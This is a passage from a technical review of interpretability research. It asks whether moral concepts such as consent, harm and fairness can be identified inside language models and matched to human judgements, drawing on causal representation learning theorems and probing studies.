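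With three concepts and three scores, T-MEX runs nine tests, and six of them should find no relation. If each of those six has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the other three always find a relation, a perfect machine will average at most 0.3 mismatches. The tests require the true value of every concept, which for moral concepts means labels from the people concerned. They don't measure the shape of the relation, so the scrambled five-level harm scale would pass. All three machines in the table above would also pass, because T-MEX doesn't examine the links between a machine's own variables.

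Two newer measures compare relations between concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, start with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving towards one pole always means moving away from the other. Diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which makes no sense until they add the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept like this "frustrating". In a trained model, they take the directions for two known concepts and a third direction found by a sparse autoencoder, and look for cases where

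sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

Z is the similarity between the two known directions, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the third. The calculation gives more weight to directions that affect a model's predictions in borderline cases. Without this weighting, the method did not reliably detect frustration.

In the shift example, the three concepts fit together because harm and unfairness both fall as agreement rises, and they rise with each other. But suppose the model also has a direction for high stakes, as in surgery, where patients usually sign a consent form and more can go wrong. If that direction is positively related to both agreement and harm, the triple of stakes, agreement and harm is frustrated, because agreement and harm are negatively related to each other.

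In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottlenecks less accurate without making the task harder for a black-box model. Parisini and colleagues then trained bottlenecks to detect sarcasm in news headlines, using positive and negative sentiment as concepts. Adding the intensity of the sentiment as a concept reduced the frustration between those two. Adding a wing pattern to a model that distinguishes gulls from terns had the same effect. The evidence from these real tasks is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 over ten rounds of training that would normally share most of their data. Frustration is better understood as a hint that a concept is missing from the list. It isn't necessarily an error in the model, because the sentiment ratings themselves show the same pattern of signs.

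Their other measure, semantic fidelity, is closer to the question of a match. It compares the covariances of the predicted concepts with the true ones:

β = ‖Cov(predicted) − Cov(true)‖ / ‖Cov(true)‖.

Despite the measure's name, the best β is zero. For the shift data, scores with the right variances but no correlations between them would have a β of about 0.53, so the measure would detect a method that wrongly removed the correlations between these concepts. But covariances have no direction, so once their scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, all three machines in the table have a β of zero, including the one whose link between harm and agreement runs in the wrong direction.

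*Abstraction Alignment* (2024) compares a model with a graph of human concepts and their relations, but uses the model's decisions as a stand-in for its internal representation. This can reveal that a model confuses concepts in unexpected ways, but not what would happen if someone changed a concept inside the model. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) does change concepts inside the model. One of its criteria is that replacing the value of an absent concept should leave the model's output unchanged. These edits keep the other concepts fixed, so they test a concept's effect on the output but not on other concepts.

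The steering experiment by Mueller and colleagues comes closest to testing relations between concepts. They changed one concept inside a language model and used probes to measure how much every other concept changed. Their ideal result was no change in unrelated concepts, which is the wrong target for agreement and harm because agreement affects harm. Researchers could keep the procedure but replace the target of zero change with the effects found in people. In the shift example, changing agreement from no to yes should lower the harm score by 6 points and the unfairness score by 4, while changing harm should not affect the other two. For real moral concepts, researchers can't set these targets until someone runs experiments on how judgements of consent, harm and fairness affect one another.

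## Establishing whether entangled concepts can be recovered from data

Comparing a machine with people requires labels, and labels for consent, harm and fairness are expensive. Supervision would be much easier if an algorithm could find the concepts, and the links between them, from a large enough collection of texts or activations. That depends on whether the concepts are identifiable. A hidden variable is identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind would fit only one description of it, apart from harmless differences in naming, order and scale.

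### Two hidden models that fit the same data

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a numerical example of two different hidden models that fit the same data. Their variables have no names, but agreement and harm suit them well. Let both be graded quantities that average zero, and suppose that

harm = other − agreement,

where "other" stands for everything else that affects harm. Agreement and "other" are independent, normally distributed and have a variance of 1. A researcher sees none of these quantities, only two readings:

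X₁ = 2 × agreement − 2 × harm
X₂ = 2 × harm − agreement

Replacing harm with "other − agreement" gives

X₁ = 4 × agreement − 2 × other
X₂ = 2 × other − 3 × agreement

The readings would therefore look the same if the two hidden quantities were agreement and "other", which are independent. In both models X₁ has a variance of 20, X₂ has a variance of 13 and their covariance is −16, so more data of the same kind would never distinguish the two models. An algorithm that chose the independent model would return "other" in place of harm. "Other" is the part of harm that agreement does not predict, and concept whitening puts the same quantity on its harm axis.

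An experiment on agreement doesn't distinguish the two models. If an experimenter cuts the variance of agreement to a quarter, both models give variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7. The experimenter can distinguish them by cutting harm off from agreement and letting it vary by itself with a variance of 1. The readings then have variances of 8 and 5 and a covariance of −6, and changing one quantity in the independent model cannot produce this result. Changing "other" leaves the variance of X₁ at 16 or more, and changing agreement enough to bring that variance down to 8 makes the covariance −7.

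### Why independence is not enough

Some researchers have tried to avoid experiments by looking for hidden factors that are independent of each other. Comon showed in 1994 that this works if the readings are weighted sums of independent factors that don't follow a normal distribution. It fails if the factors can combine in any smooth way. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a version of this in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues proved one for modern representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018).

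A rotation shows why observations alone can't identify two independent factors. We can stretch each factor until it follows a standard normal distribution, which gives us two variables, a and b. We then replace these with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal, and undo the stretching. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and are just as independent, but each now depends on both of the old ones. A flexible enough model can reverse the rotation before it produces the text or picture, so the observations don't change.

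Locatello and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that infinite data would not solve this problem. They accept that real data have structure the theorem ignores, and that some algorithms may happen to favour the right answer. Independence alone would not explain such a success, though. The theorem formally covers only independent factors, but in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

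Dependence adds a further ambiguity. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out that one can always replace causally related variables with the independent chance terms behind them, as the example above replaced harm with "other". An algorithm can then also rotate those terms.

The variables don't have to be independent either. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan et al., 2022) proves that an algorithm can recover dependent variables from ordinary data if every combination of their values is possible. Suppose agreement and harm each run from 0 to 10 and all combinations occur, even if some are rare. Plotted against each other, the cases fill a square. If an algorithm slants or rotates the axes, the cases no longer fill a rectangle aligned with them, so the algorithm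 can find the right axes by looking for that rectangle. The proof requires continuous variables with a limited range and a polynomial relation between the variables and the data. It would not cover theft and consent, because theft with the owner's consent is a contradiction.

In simulations by Ahuja and colleagues, this method's estimates had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true variables when those variables were independent and uniformly distributed. The average correlations dropped to between 0.59 and 0.73 when causal links restricted which combinations of values were possible.

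### What interventions add

Interventional causal representation learning uses several datasets, each produced after a change to one or more hidden variables. The researcher sees the resulting pictures or texts but may not know which variables changed. A do-intervention fixes a variable at one value. A perfect intervention makes a variable vary randomly, independently of its causes, as in the experiment on harm above. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence.

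Ahuja and colleagues' proof for do-interventions shows how such data help. If the relation between the hidden variables and the data is polynomial, an algorithm can first recover the variables up to a linear mixture. Suppose harm has the same value in every case in one dataset. The algorithm then looks for a weighted sum of the recovered variables that stays constant throughout that dataset. Any sum that included agreement would vary with it, so the constant sum must measure harm alone. The proof allows any dependence between the variables, even a loop like the one between harm and wrongness.

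*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any smooth relation between the hidden variables and the data, but requires linear equations with normal noise among the hidden variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that restriction too, but need more experiments. The table gives the conditions for the main results. "Ordinary data" means data without an intervention.

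| Result | Hidden variables | Relation to the data | Datasets needed | Total for three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any dependence | Polynomial | Ordinary data and one do-intervention per variable | 4 |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear equations | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | 4 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear equations, normal noise | Any smooth one-to-one function | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | 4 |
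| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any equations without loops | Any smooth one-to-one function | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | Does not apply |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any equations without loops | Any smooth one-to-one function | Two different perfect interventions per variable | 6 |

Squires and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, at least this many single-variable interventions are necessary in their setting. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) gives a much lower count for interventions that change several variables at once. Under its model's assumptions, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. This is plausible because, for example, three experiments are enough to give each of eight variables its own pattern of "changed" and "unchanged".

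The conditions in the proofs by von Kügelgen and colleagues are hard for moral concepts to meet. The variables must be continuous, every combination of values must be possible, and no unlisted common cause may affect two of the variables. Yes-or-no verdicts are not continuous, and pooling strict and lenient observers introduces an unlisted common cause. The two-variable theorem also assumes that the ordinary and altered distributions are not tuned to each other by coincidence.

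Their "unknown" interventions are also partly known, because with more than two variables the researcher must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the variables' names.

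Most of the tests so far use simulated data. Ahuja and colleagues tested their method on pictures of two balls. The pictures are not a polynomial function of the balls' coordinates, and in this case their theory guarantees only approximate recovery, given many interventions. With one do-intervention per coordinate, the average correlation with the true coordinates was 0.33 to 0.43. It rose to between 0.77 and 0.88 with five and hardly improved with nine. Squires and colleagues tested their method on a simulation based on gene-expression data, using between one million and 100 million samples. Identifiability describes what unlimited data would allow, so a concept can be identifiable and still not be recoverable from a few thousand labelled stories.

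### When an intervention only weakens a dependence

Suppose that the experimenter in the first example halves the effect of agreement instead of removing it, so that harm = other − 0.5 × agreement. Consider the mixed variable

M = harm − 0.5 × agreement.

In ordinary data M equals other − 1.5 × agreement, and after the experiment it equals other − agreement. M therefore behaves just like a real variable that the experiment has made less dependent on agreement. The readings fit M as well as they fit harm, and the same would be true if almost any other number replaced the 0.5 in M. M mixes concepts in the same way as the score H + 0.5 × (1 − C) from the earlier sections. A perfect intervention would distinguish M from harm, because it would make harm independent of agreement but leave M dependent on it.

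The order of causes can still be recovered despite this ambiguity. Squires and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per variable shows which variables are upstream of which, provided that each intervention changes more than the amount of chance variation. These interventions don't show which effects are direct. Buchholz and colleagues extend this result and state that soft interventions identify neither the full graph nor the hidden variables, even when the hidden variables relate linearly to the data. If an experiment on harm changes only "other", the independent model fits again, and even the order can't be recovered.

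Some soft interventions do better. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the altered variable can take every value in its range, whatever its causes are, an algorithm can at least separate some groups of variables from others. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines this kind of recovery by the equation

Z_B = Ψ(Z*_B),

where Z*_B is a group of true variables, Z_B is the corresponding group of learned ones, and Ψ is a function that one can reverse. As in a match between blocks, the variables inside a group may be mixed, so a group that also contained agreement might not support a threshold on harm alone.

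### Recovering only the concepts that matter

A language model's activations reflect far more hidden factors than anyone could change one by one. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore try to recover only a chosen set of concepts. They treat a simple concept as a direction in a hidden space, so its value is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. They filter data instead of intervening. For example, a researcher collects a general set of texts, selects those that seem harmful to a particular degree, and does the same for other concepts.

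*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* proves that n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n simple concepts, under assumptions it calls mild. Five datasets would therefore be enough for agreement, harm and unfairness. Most earlier results require at least one dataset for every hidden dimension. The recovered concepts are unique except for their order, zero point and scale. The concepts can be correlated, as long as no concept's direction is a weighted sum of the others. The published paper also reports tests on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

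Filtering for harm does not show what causes harm. In the shift example, only 20% of harmful cases have agreement, whether agreement affects harm or harm affects agreement. Filtered data can therefore help find the concepts but leave the direction of causation between them undetermined.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that an algorithm can compare classes of things and separate the concepts unique to one class from those of another, without assuming any particular kind of equation. Pictures of sharks and turtles may both involve the sea, for example, but only the turtle has a shell. Recovering every concept that differs between classes requires "structural diversity". For each concept, there must be a set of classes in which only one involves that concept and the rest together involve all the other concepts. Dog breeds that all bark and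 have fur would fail this condition.

Their proof also assumes that the concepts are independent once the class is known. Their example is wings and feathers, which are related in general but independent among birds. Agreement and harm, however, would still be correlated among cases that are all shift changes. Sorting the cases by agreement would make harm and unfairness independent within each group, but structural diversity would then fail because both verdicts vary between the same groups. This theorem is therefore of little use for the entangled concepts in the running example.

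A more promising method learns from pairs of texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the activations for one text from those for another and trains an autoencoder on the differences. For example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three ways, but the shape and the object are the same. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. The autoencoder must reconstruct each difference using as few changes as possible.

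Suppose that a third of the pairs change only agreement, a third change only harm and a third change both. With the correct two variables, an average of 1.33 variables change per pair. If the algorithm used "agreement + harm" and "harm" instead, a change in harm alone would alter both variables, and the average would rise to 1.67. If agreement and harm always changed together, the correct variables would not have this advantage.

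The theorem requires the model to represent concepts linearly, with a separate direction for each concept that changes. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together change every other concept. The concepts can be statistically dependent, but the sizes of their changes must vary continuously. Otherwise, a rise in agreement could always cancel an equal fall in harm, and "agreement + harm" would appear not to have changed. Under these conditions, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues recover the concept changes up to order and scale, but not the causal graph. Agreement and harm could meet the conditions if people gave graded ratings and the texts included enough cases in which only one changed.

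### What labels settle and what they leave open

Labels solve several of these problems. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts from hidden variables that an algorithm has already recovered up to order and rescaling. Labels are then needed only to match each variable to its concept and to fit one regression per concept that converts the machine's scale into the human one. This step needs no further interventions and would also correct a scrambled or reversed harm scale.

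Even perfect labels do not show the direction of causation, because the shift data fit both causal stories from the first section. In each story, agreement and harm occur together with probability 0.1, neither occurs with probability 0.1, and each occurs alone with probability 0.4. The stories differ in what happens when somebody forces a verdict.

| | Agreement causes harm | Harm causes agreement |
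|---|---|---|
| Starting point | P(C=1) = 0.5 | P(H=1) = 0.5 |
| Effect | P(H=1) is 0.2 if C=1 and 0.8 if C=0 | P(C=1) is 0.2 if H=1 and 0.8 if H=0 |
| P(H=1) after do(C=1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P(C=1) after do(H=1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A supervisor who expected consent to reduce harm verdicts to 20% would be right if the consent verdict affects the harm verdict, and wrong if the harm verdict affects the consent verdict. An experiment that forces the consent verdict, C, would reveal the mistake, because the two verdicts would stay linked only in the first case.

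*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) gives the general rule for variables that researchers can observe. Two graphs remain indistinguishable if, under every intervention in the set, they have the same links and the same places where two unlinked causes share an effect. A single experiment can also fail to determine how two variables are related. If P(H=1) stays at 0.5 after do(C=1), harm may cause agreement or the two may share a cause, and only an experiment on harm can distinguish these cases.

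Labels make these experiments much more informative. When agreement and harm are labeled and have no common cause, changing agreement is enough to determine which one causes the other. In the first example, where both were hidden, changing agreement didn't reveal that they were related.

### What an intervention on harm could be in a text

Experimenters who work with text often use minimal pairs, two passages that differ in as few words as possible. For example, "She had asked for the Saturday off" and "She had asked to keep the Saturday" make opposite requests. Such pairs show the same case before and after a change, and data of this kind are rare in fields such as biology. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2022 result that hidden causal variables and their structure can be identified from such pairs, even when what changed is unknown. The result requires both members of a pair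 to share the same chance terms, so everything the change doesn't affect must stay fixed.

It is hard to guarantee that an edit to a scenario changes only whether readers judge it harmful. Suppose that adding the line about needing the pay for the rent makes every reader call the shift change harmful, but also lowers the share who accept that the employee agreed from 50% to 30%. If 30% of readers who accept the agreement call the change unfair, and 70% of those who don't, the share of unfairness verdicts rises from 50% to 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 58%. An analyst who treated the new line as an intervention on harm alone, do(H=1), would conclude that harm raises unfairness by 8 percentage points, although it has no effect on unfairness in this model.

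Fresh verdicts on every concept would show that readers had become less likely to judge that the employee agreed, but not whether the new line caused this directly or through the harm verdict. Discarding every pair in which the agreement verdict changed would therefore be risky, because it could remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It would be better to raise the harm in several unrelated ways. For example, the company could announce afterwards that everybody who worked that Saturday will get a large bonus, which makes the employee's loss worse but isn't evidence of what she wanted beforehand. If readers still became less willing to accept that she had agreed, the harm verdict would be a more likely explanation.

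Most rewrites are also soft interventions. A bigger loss may raise the rate of harm verdicts from 80% to 95% when the employee did not agree and from 20% to 60% when they did, so agreement still matters. A perfect intervention would require a fact that settles the verdict whatever the employee agreed to, perhaps a serious injury. No such fact exists under Feinberg's definition of harm, because a person who freely consents is never harmed. The theorems that require a perfect intervention on harm would therefore not apply.

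Stating the verdict outright doesn't solve the problem, because readers might well treat it as an observation rather than an intervention. If the story ended with "a court later found that the change had harmed her", they might well infer that she had not agreed.

### Which claims about language models the evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about language models into three levels, using refusal as an example. An associational claim is that certain activations correlate with refusing a request. An interventional claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it complied with. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

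A successful probe for harm supports only a claim at the first level. If moving the activations along a "harm" direction changes the model's answers, the supervisor has found a way to control the model. But the direction may also affect agreement and unfairness, and other directions may work equally well. Calling it the model's concept of harm would require more evidence, such as evidence that it has the same effect on new kinds of text and that its effects combine with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

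Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for changes to the machine itself, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and one altered activation. It is harder to know whether that alteration corresponds to a change in harm alone. The data limit what anyone can establish about this. If harm never rose in the texts unless agreement fell, researchers could not use those texts to separate the two.

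In a review of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use only out of habit, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

How much a supervisor needs to identify depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that sorting cases into two classes requires identifying the concepts only up to a linear mixture. A classifier trained on harm labels could recover harm from agreement and M by adding half the agreement back to M. Steering may require only separating out a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variable. Lowering harm without directly changing agreement is closer to editing, even though the supervisor would do it by steering.

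Some researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, favour judging methods pragmatically, by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that such success may not carry over to new conditions unless the tests rule out other explanations. For example, the earlier "harm" probe that actually detects a lack of consent would miss operations that injured consenting patients. This is a good reason to ask what the data can identify. But the theorems guarantee nothing if their assumptions are false, and nobody has shown that language models represent moral concepts in the way the proofs require. Even a perfectly recovered variable might distinguish cases only by injury, while people's judgments of harm also depend on insult or lost pay. Only comparing the variable with those judgments would reveal the difference.

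## Reading moral concepts from a language model and comparing them with people's

Researchers have begun to compare moral concepts inside language models with people's judgements, mostly in small open models. They choose texts that differ in a concept, compute a direction from the model's activations on those texts, and check it against people's ratings of other texts. They can then test whether several directions relate to one another as the matching human judgements do. This step matters most for entangled concepts, but researchers often leave it out.

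### From contrasting texts to a score

To find a moral direction, Cho and colleagues used 48 sentences about very good acts, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 about very bad ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They recorded the activations x at the end of each sentence and computed

d = (average x for the good acts) − (average x for the bad acts).

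Once d is rescaled to length 1, the moral score of any new sentence is d · x. To validate the direction, they scored 464 other scenarios that people had rated in earlier studies, and the scores correlated with the ratings. The scores did not correlate with ratings of the size of animals or the temperature of US states, so the direction was not just a general "high or low" axis.

A direction can pass both checks and still contain a second concept. Suppose a machine stores agreement and harm on two perpendicular axes, and a researcher computes a harm direction from the 100 shift cases. Harmful and harmless cases differ by 1 along the harm axis. The person agreed in 20% of the harmful cases and 80% of the harmless ones, so the two groups also differ by −0.6 along the agreement axis. The computed harm direction is therefore (1, −0.6), and the same calculation gives (−0.6, 1) for agreement.

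The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is −1.2 / 1.36, or −0.88. Scores along these directions correlate at −0.97 across the 100 cases, while the observer's verdicts correlate at −0.6. The choice of texts exaggerated the link between agreement and harm, but a supervisor might attribute the exaggeration to the machine.

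Matched pairs avoid this mistake. If the researcher compares each harmful case with a harmless one that has the same agreement verdict, and finds the agreement direction in the same way, the two directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, and the scores correlate at −0.6, as they should. A cosine of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the concepts are unrelated. Researchers can calculate correlations between human verdicts but not cosines, so the fairest comparison uses the model's scores and people's ratings for the same texts.

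### When a correlation is a mistake

Cho and colleagues' main test has such a human baseline. Across the 68 sentences, people's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, so the correlation of 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B's ratings is a sign of confusion between the two concepts. For agreement and harm, however, a strong correlation would be correct.

One group of people rated morality and another rated grammar, so the 0.05 baseline does not measure whether one person's moral disapproval would affect that same person's view of the grammar.

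People also disagree with each other, so a model cannot be expected to match them perfectly. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely people agree about non-moral language. It compared both their ratings and the pattern of similarities between sentences. The similarity patterns correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between people. In the second of two studies, they correlated at 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people for sarcasm and slang, although the models had matched people's ratings fairly well. A model can therefore rate sentences much as people do and still relate the sentences to each other differently.

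In Qwen2.5 7B, the distortion runs only from morality to grammar. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings, so bad grammar did not make an act seem worse. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings but also at 0.45 with their moral ratings. The activations had the same asymmetry, which a single correlation between the moral and grammar scores would have hidden. At the layer where the two scores were most correlated, the immorality of an act affected the grammar score, while grammatical errors had no clear effect on the moral score.

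A second set of 68 sentences replaced the grammatical errors with irrelevant objects of different prices. The kidney donor, for example, notices a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. When Cho and colleagues asked for the object's value, Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with its own moral ratings and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the retail price. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.15. Both models apparently give an object a lower value when the sentence describes someone doing something terrible.

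For the price result, though, Cho and colleagues had no human ratings, so they compared the models with shop prices. Shoppers who don't recognize a watch might also guess a lower price when the story is about selling fake cancer medicine. The models are clearly wrong about the prices, but the experiment doesn't show that people would do better.

Not all models show this confusion. Large closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not confuse price with morality (correlations of 0.00 and −0.01), but smaller closed models such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did (0.46 and 0.28). Cho and colleagues report that closed models do not confuse grammar with morality, but in their full results the grammar ratings of GPT-3.5, an old closed model, correlated at 0.56 with people's moral ratings, more than those of any open model they tested. The open models GPT-OSS 120B and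 Kimi K2.5 showed almost none of either confusion. The differences therefore more likely come from how developers train each family of models than from whether the models are open.

#### Ruling out rare text

Immoral sentences and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, and a model might rate anything unusual lower. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity correlated at −0.15 with its moral ratings and −0.59 with its grammar ratings. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings with perplexity held constant is

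(0.46 − 0.15 × 0.59) / √((1 − 0.15²)(1 − 0.59²)) ≈ 0.47,

so perplexity explains almost none of it. (Cho and colleagues print 0.0491, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since they describe the correlation as high and statistically significant.) They also chose variants of the sentences in which the ungrammatical ones were no more surprising than the grammatical ones, and the correlation was still 0.40.

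Versions of three models without instruction training showed the same overlap in their activations, so instruction training is not needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text, which is plausible but untested.

#### What the repair does

Cho and colleagues then changed the activations while the models gave their ratings. The formula for removing a direction d of length 1 is

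x′ = x − α(d · x)d.

With α = 1, the new activations have a moral score of zero. This did not work reliably, so the researchers used α = 2, which reverses the score's sign, turning 3 into −3. Using α = 2 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

This is good evidence that the moral direction affects the other ratings, but "repair" overstates what reversing it does. Suppose the grammar rating is G + 0.4M, where G is the sentence's grammaticality and M its morality. If all of M's influence passed through the moral direction, reversing that direction would change the rating to G − 0.4M, which is just as distorted. The reversal removes the distortion only if half of the influence takes another route, so that 0.2M and −0.2M cancel. It also damages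 the moral ratings, whose correlation with human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68. A supervisor could use the reversal while checking prices or grammar, but not while also relying on the moral score.

The correlation between moral and price scores also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. A supervisor reading the later layer would see moral scores tend to fall as price scores rise, the opposite of the confusion in layer 9.

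### Six moral directions

Morality and grammar should be unrelated, so errors are easy to recognize, but it is harder to say how care, fairness and loyalty should be related. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used three small models from the OLMo family and trained one probe for each of six concerns from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic, and its weights gave the direction for that concern.

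In the 1B model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. All the cosines were positive, ranging in a typical layer from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.26, we could split each direction into a part shared by all six and a part of its own, and the shared part would make up 26% of the direction's squared length. The model therefore represents the six concerns as distinct but partly overlapping.

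Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions share something that these do not, but the comparison doesn't show that the shared part is moral. It could be emotional, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not testing emotional but non-moral concepts. The non-moral concepts are also unusually varied. Tense and topic have little in common, whereas the directions for six sports or six illnesses might overlap as much as those for the six moral concerns.

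The study has no human baseline for the 0.26. It compares the directions with a grouping from moral foundations theory, which puts care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. The model's directions did not form these groups. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which clustered together in 10 of the 16 layers.

The test of that grouping could not have given a statistically significant result. There are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had been the best, the p-value would have been 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson says so and does not claim that the grouping is absent. Human data might not show the grouping either, since the links between the foundations vary between populations.

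#### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The directions for a dilemma's two concerns define a plane. On average, 11.8% of the dilemma's direction lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% for the planes of unrelated pairs. Dilemmas with a concern in common also had more similar directions than those without one, with an average cosine of 0.27 compared with 0.20.

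So a dilemma's direction partly overlaps with the directions for its two concerns, but about 88% of it lies elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as a representation of the conflict itself. A simpler explanation is that the rest reflects style, because the dilemmas are brief stories and the original sentences are plain statements. The study found that differences in style account for much of the distance between the two sets of directions.

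Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the six directions in the 7B model from 30 published vignettes, five per concern. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same concern was 0.07 for authority and no higher than 0.21, for liberty. By this measure, the old direction for a concern accounts for less than 5% of the new one, even though no conflict is involved. The directions for different concerns, computed from the original sentences with the same method, were more alike, with an average cosine of about 0.41. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, which lowers the agreement. Even so, a direction labelled "care" evidently depends a good deal on the sentences used to compute it.

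The small number of examples is a problem throughout. Each probe in the 1B model had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentences, the directions were reasonably stable from layer 6 upwards but less so in the earlier layers. Resampling cannot reveal quirks that all the sentences share, and they may share some because the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the moral and the neutral ones.

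When the test moved from plain statements to dilemmas, the directions still gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral partner in over 90% of pairs. But the thresholds learned on the plain statements no longer worked, and for authority and loyalty they did little better than chance. A supervisor would have to recalibrate the threshold for each kind of text.

### How the choice of contrast changes the answer

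Any direction found this way depends on what the researcher subtracts. Suppose the activations for a sentence about care, fairness or loyalty contain a general moral part and a part specific to that concern, while neutral sentences contain neither. Suppose also that the general part and the three specific parts each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another.

If the researcher subtracts neutral text, the care direction is "general + care" and the fairness direction is "general + fairness". Their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. If the researcher instead subtracts the average of the other two concerns, the general part cancels and leaves

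care − ½ fairness − ½ loyalty, and fairness − ½ care − ½ loyalty.

The cosine of these directions is −0.75 / 1.5 = −0.5. The same activations can therefore make the concerns look similar or opposed, depending on what is subtracted. With six concerns, subtracting the mean of the other five would give a cosine of −0.2.

The comparison texts can also add a shared part that the concepts don't have. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral sentences from several unrelated concepts, and those sentences have some peculiarity, again of length 1. Every direction then contains "minus that peculiarity", and any two have a cosine of 0.5. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with a common pool of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine was 0.53, twice the 0.26 for the moral concerns. Giving each sentence its own neutral partner largely removes this effect, so the 0.26 is much more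 informative than it would be without the pairing.

Cho and colleagues subtracted bad acts from good ones, which removes whatever the two have in common, including the fact that both raise a moral issue. A high score on their direction means that an act seems good, whereas a high score on Reblitz-Richardson's care direction means that a sentence involves care or harm.

The method of calculation also affects the cosines. For the 1B model's first layer, Reblitz-Richardson obtained an average cosine of 0.22 from the probes' weights and 0.41 from the difference between averages. A probe's weights reflect whatever best separates the two sets of sentences, while the difference between averages retains more of what the moral sentences share. Cosines from studies that use different contrasts or calculations are therefore not comparable.

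### Separable from what?

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five foundations (the six above without liberty) and about 200 violations of social norms, which are odd or rude but not immoral. For their main result, they subtracted the average activations for the norm violations from the average for each foundation.

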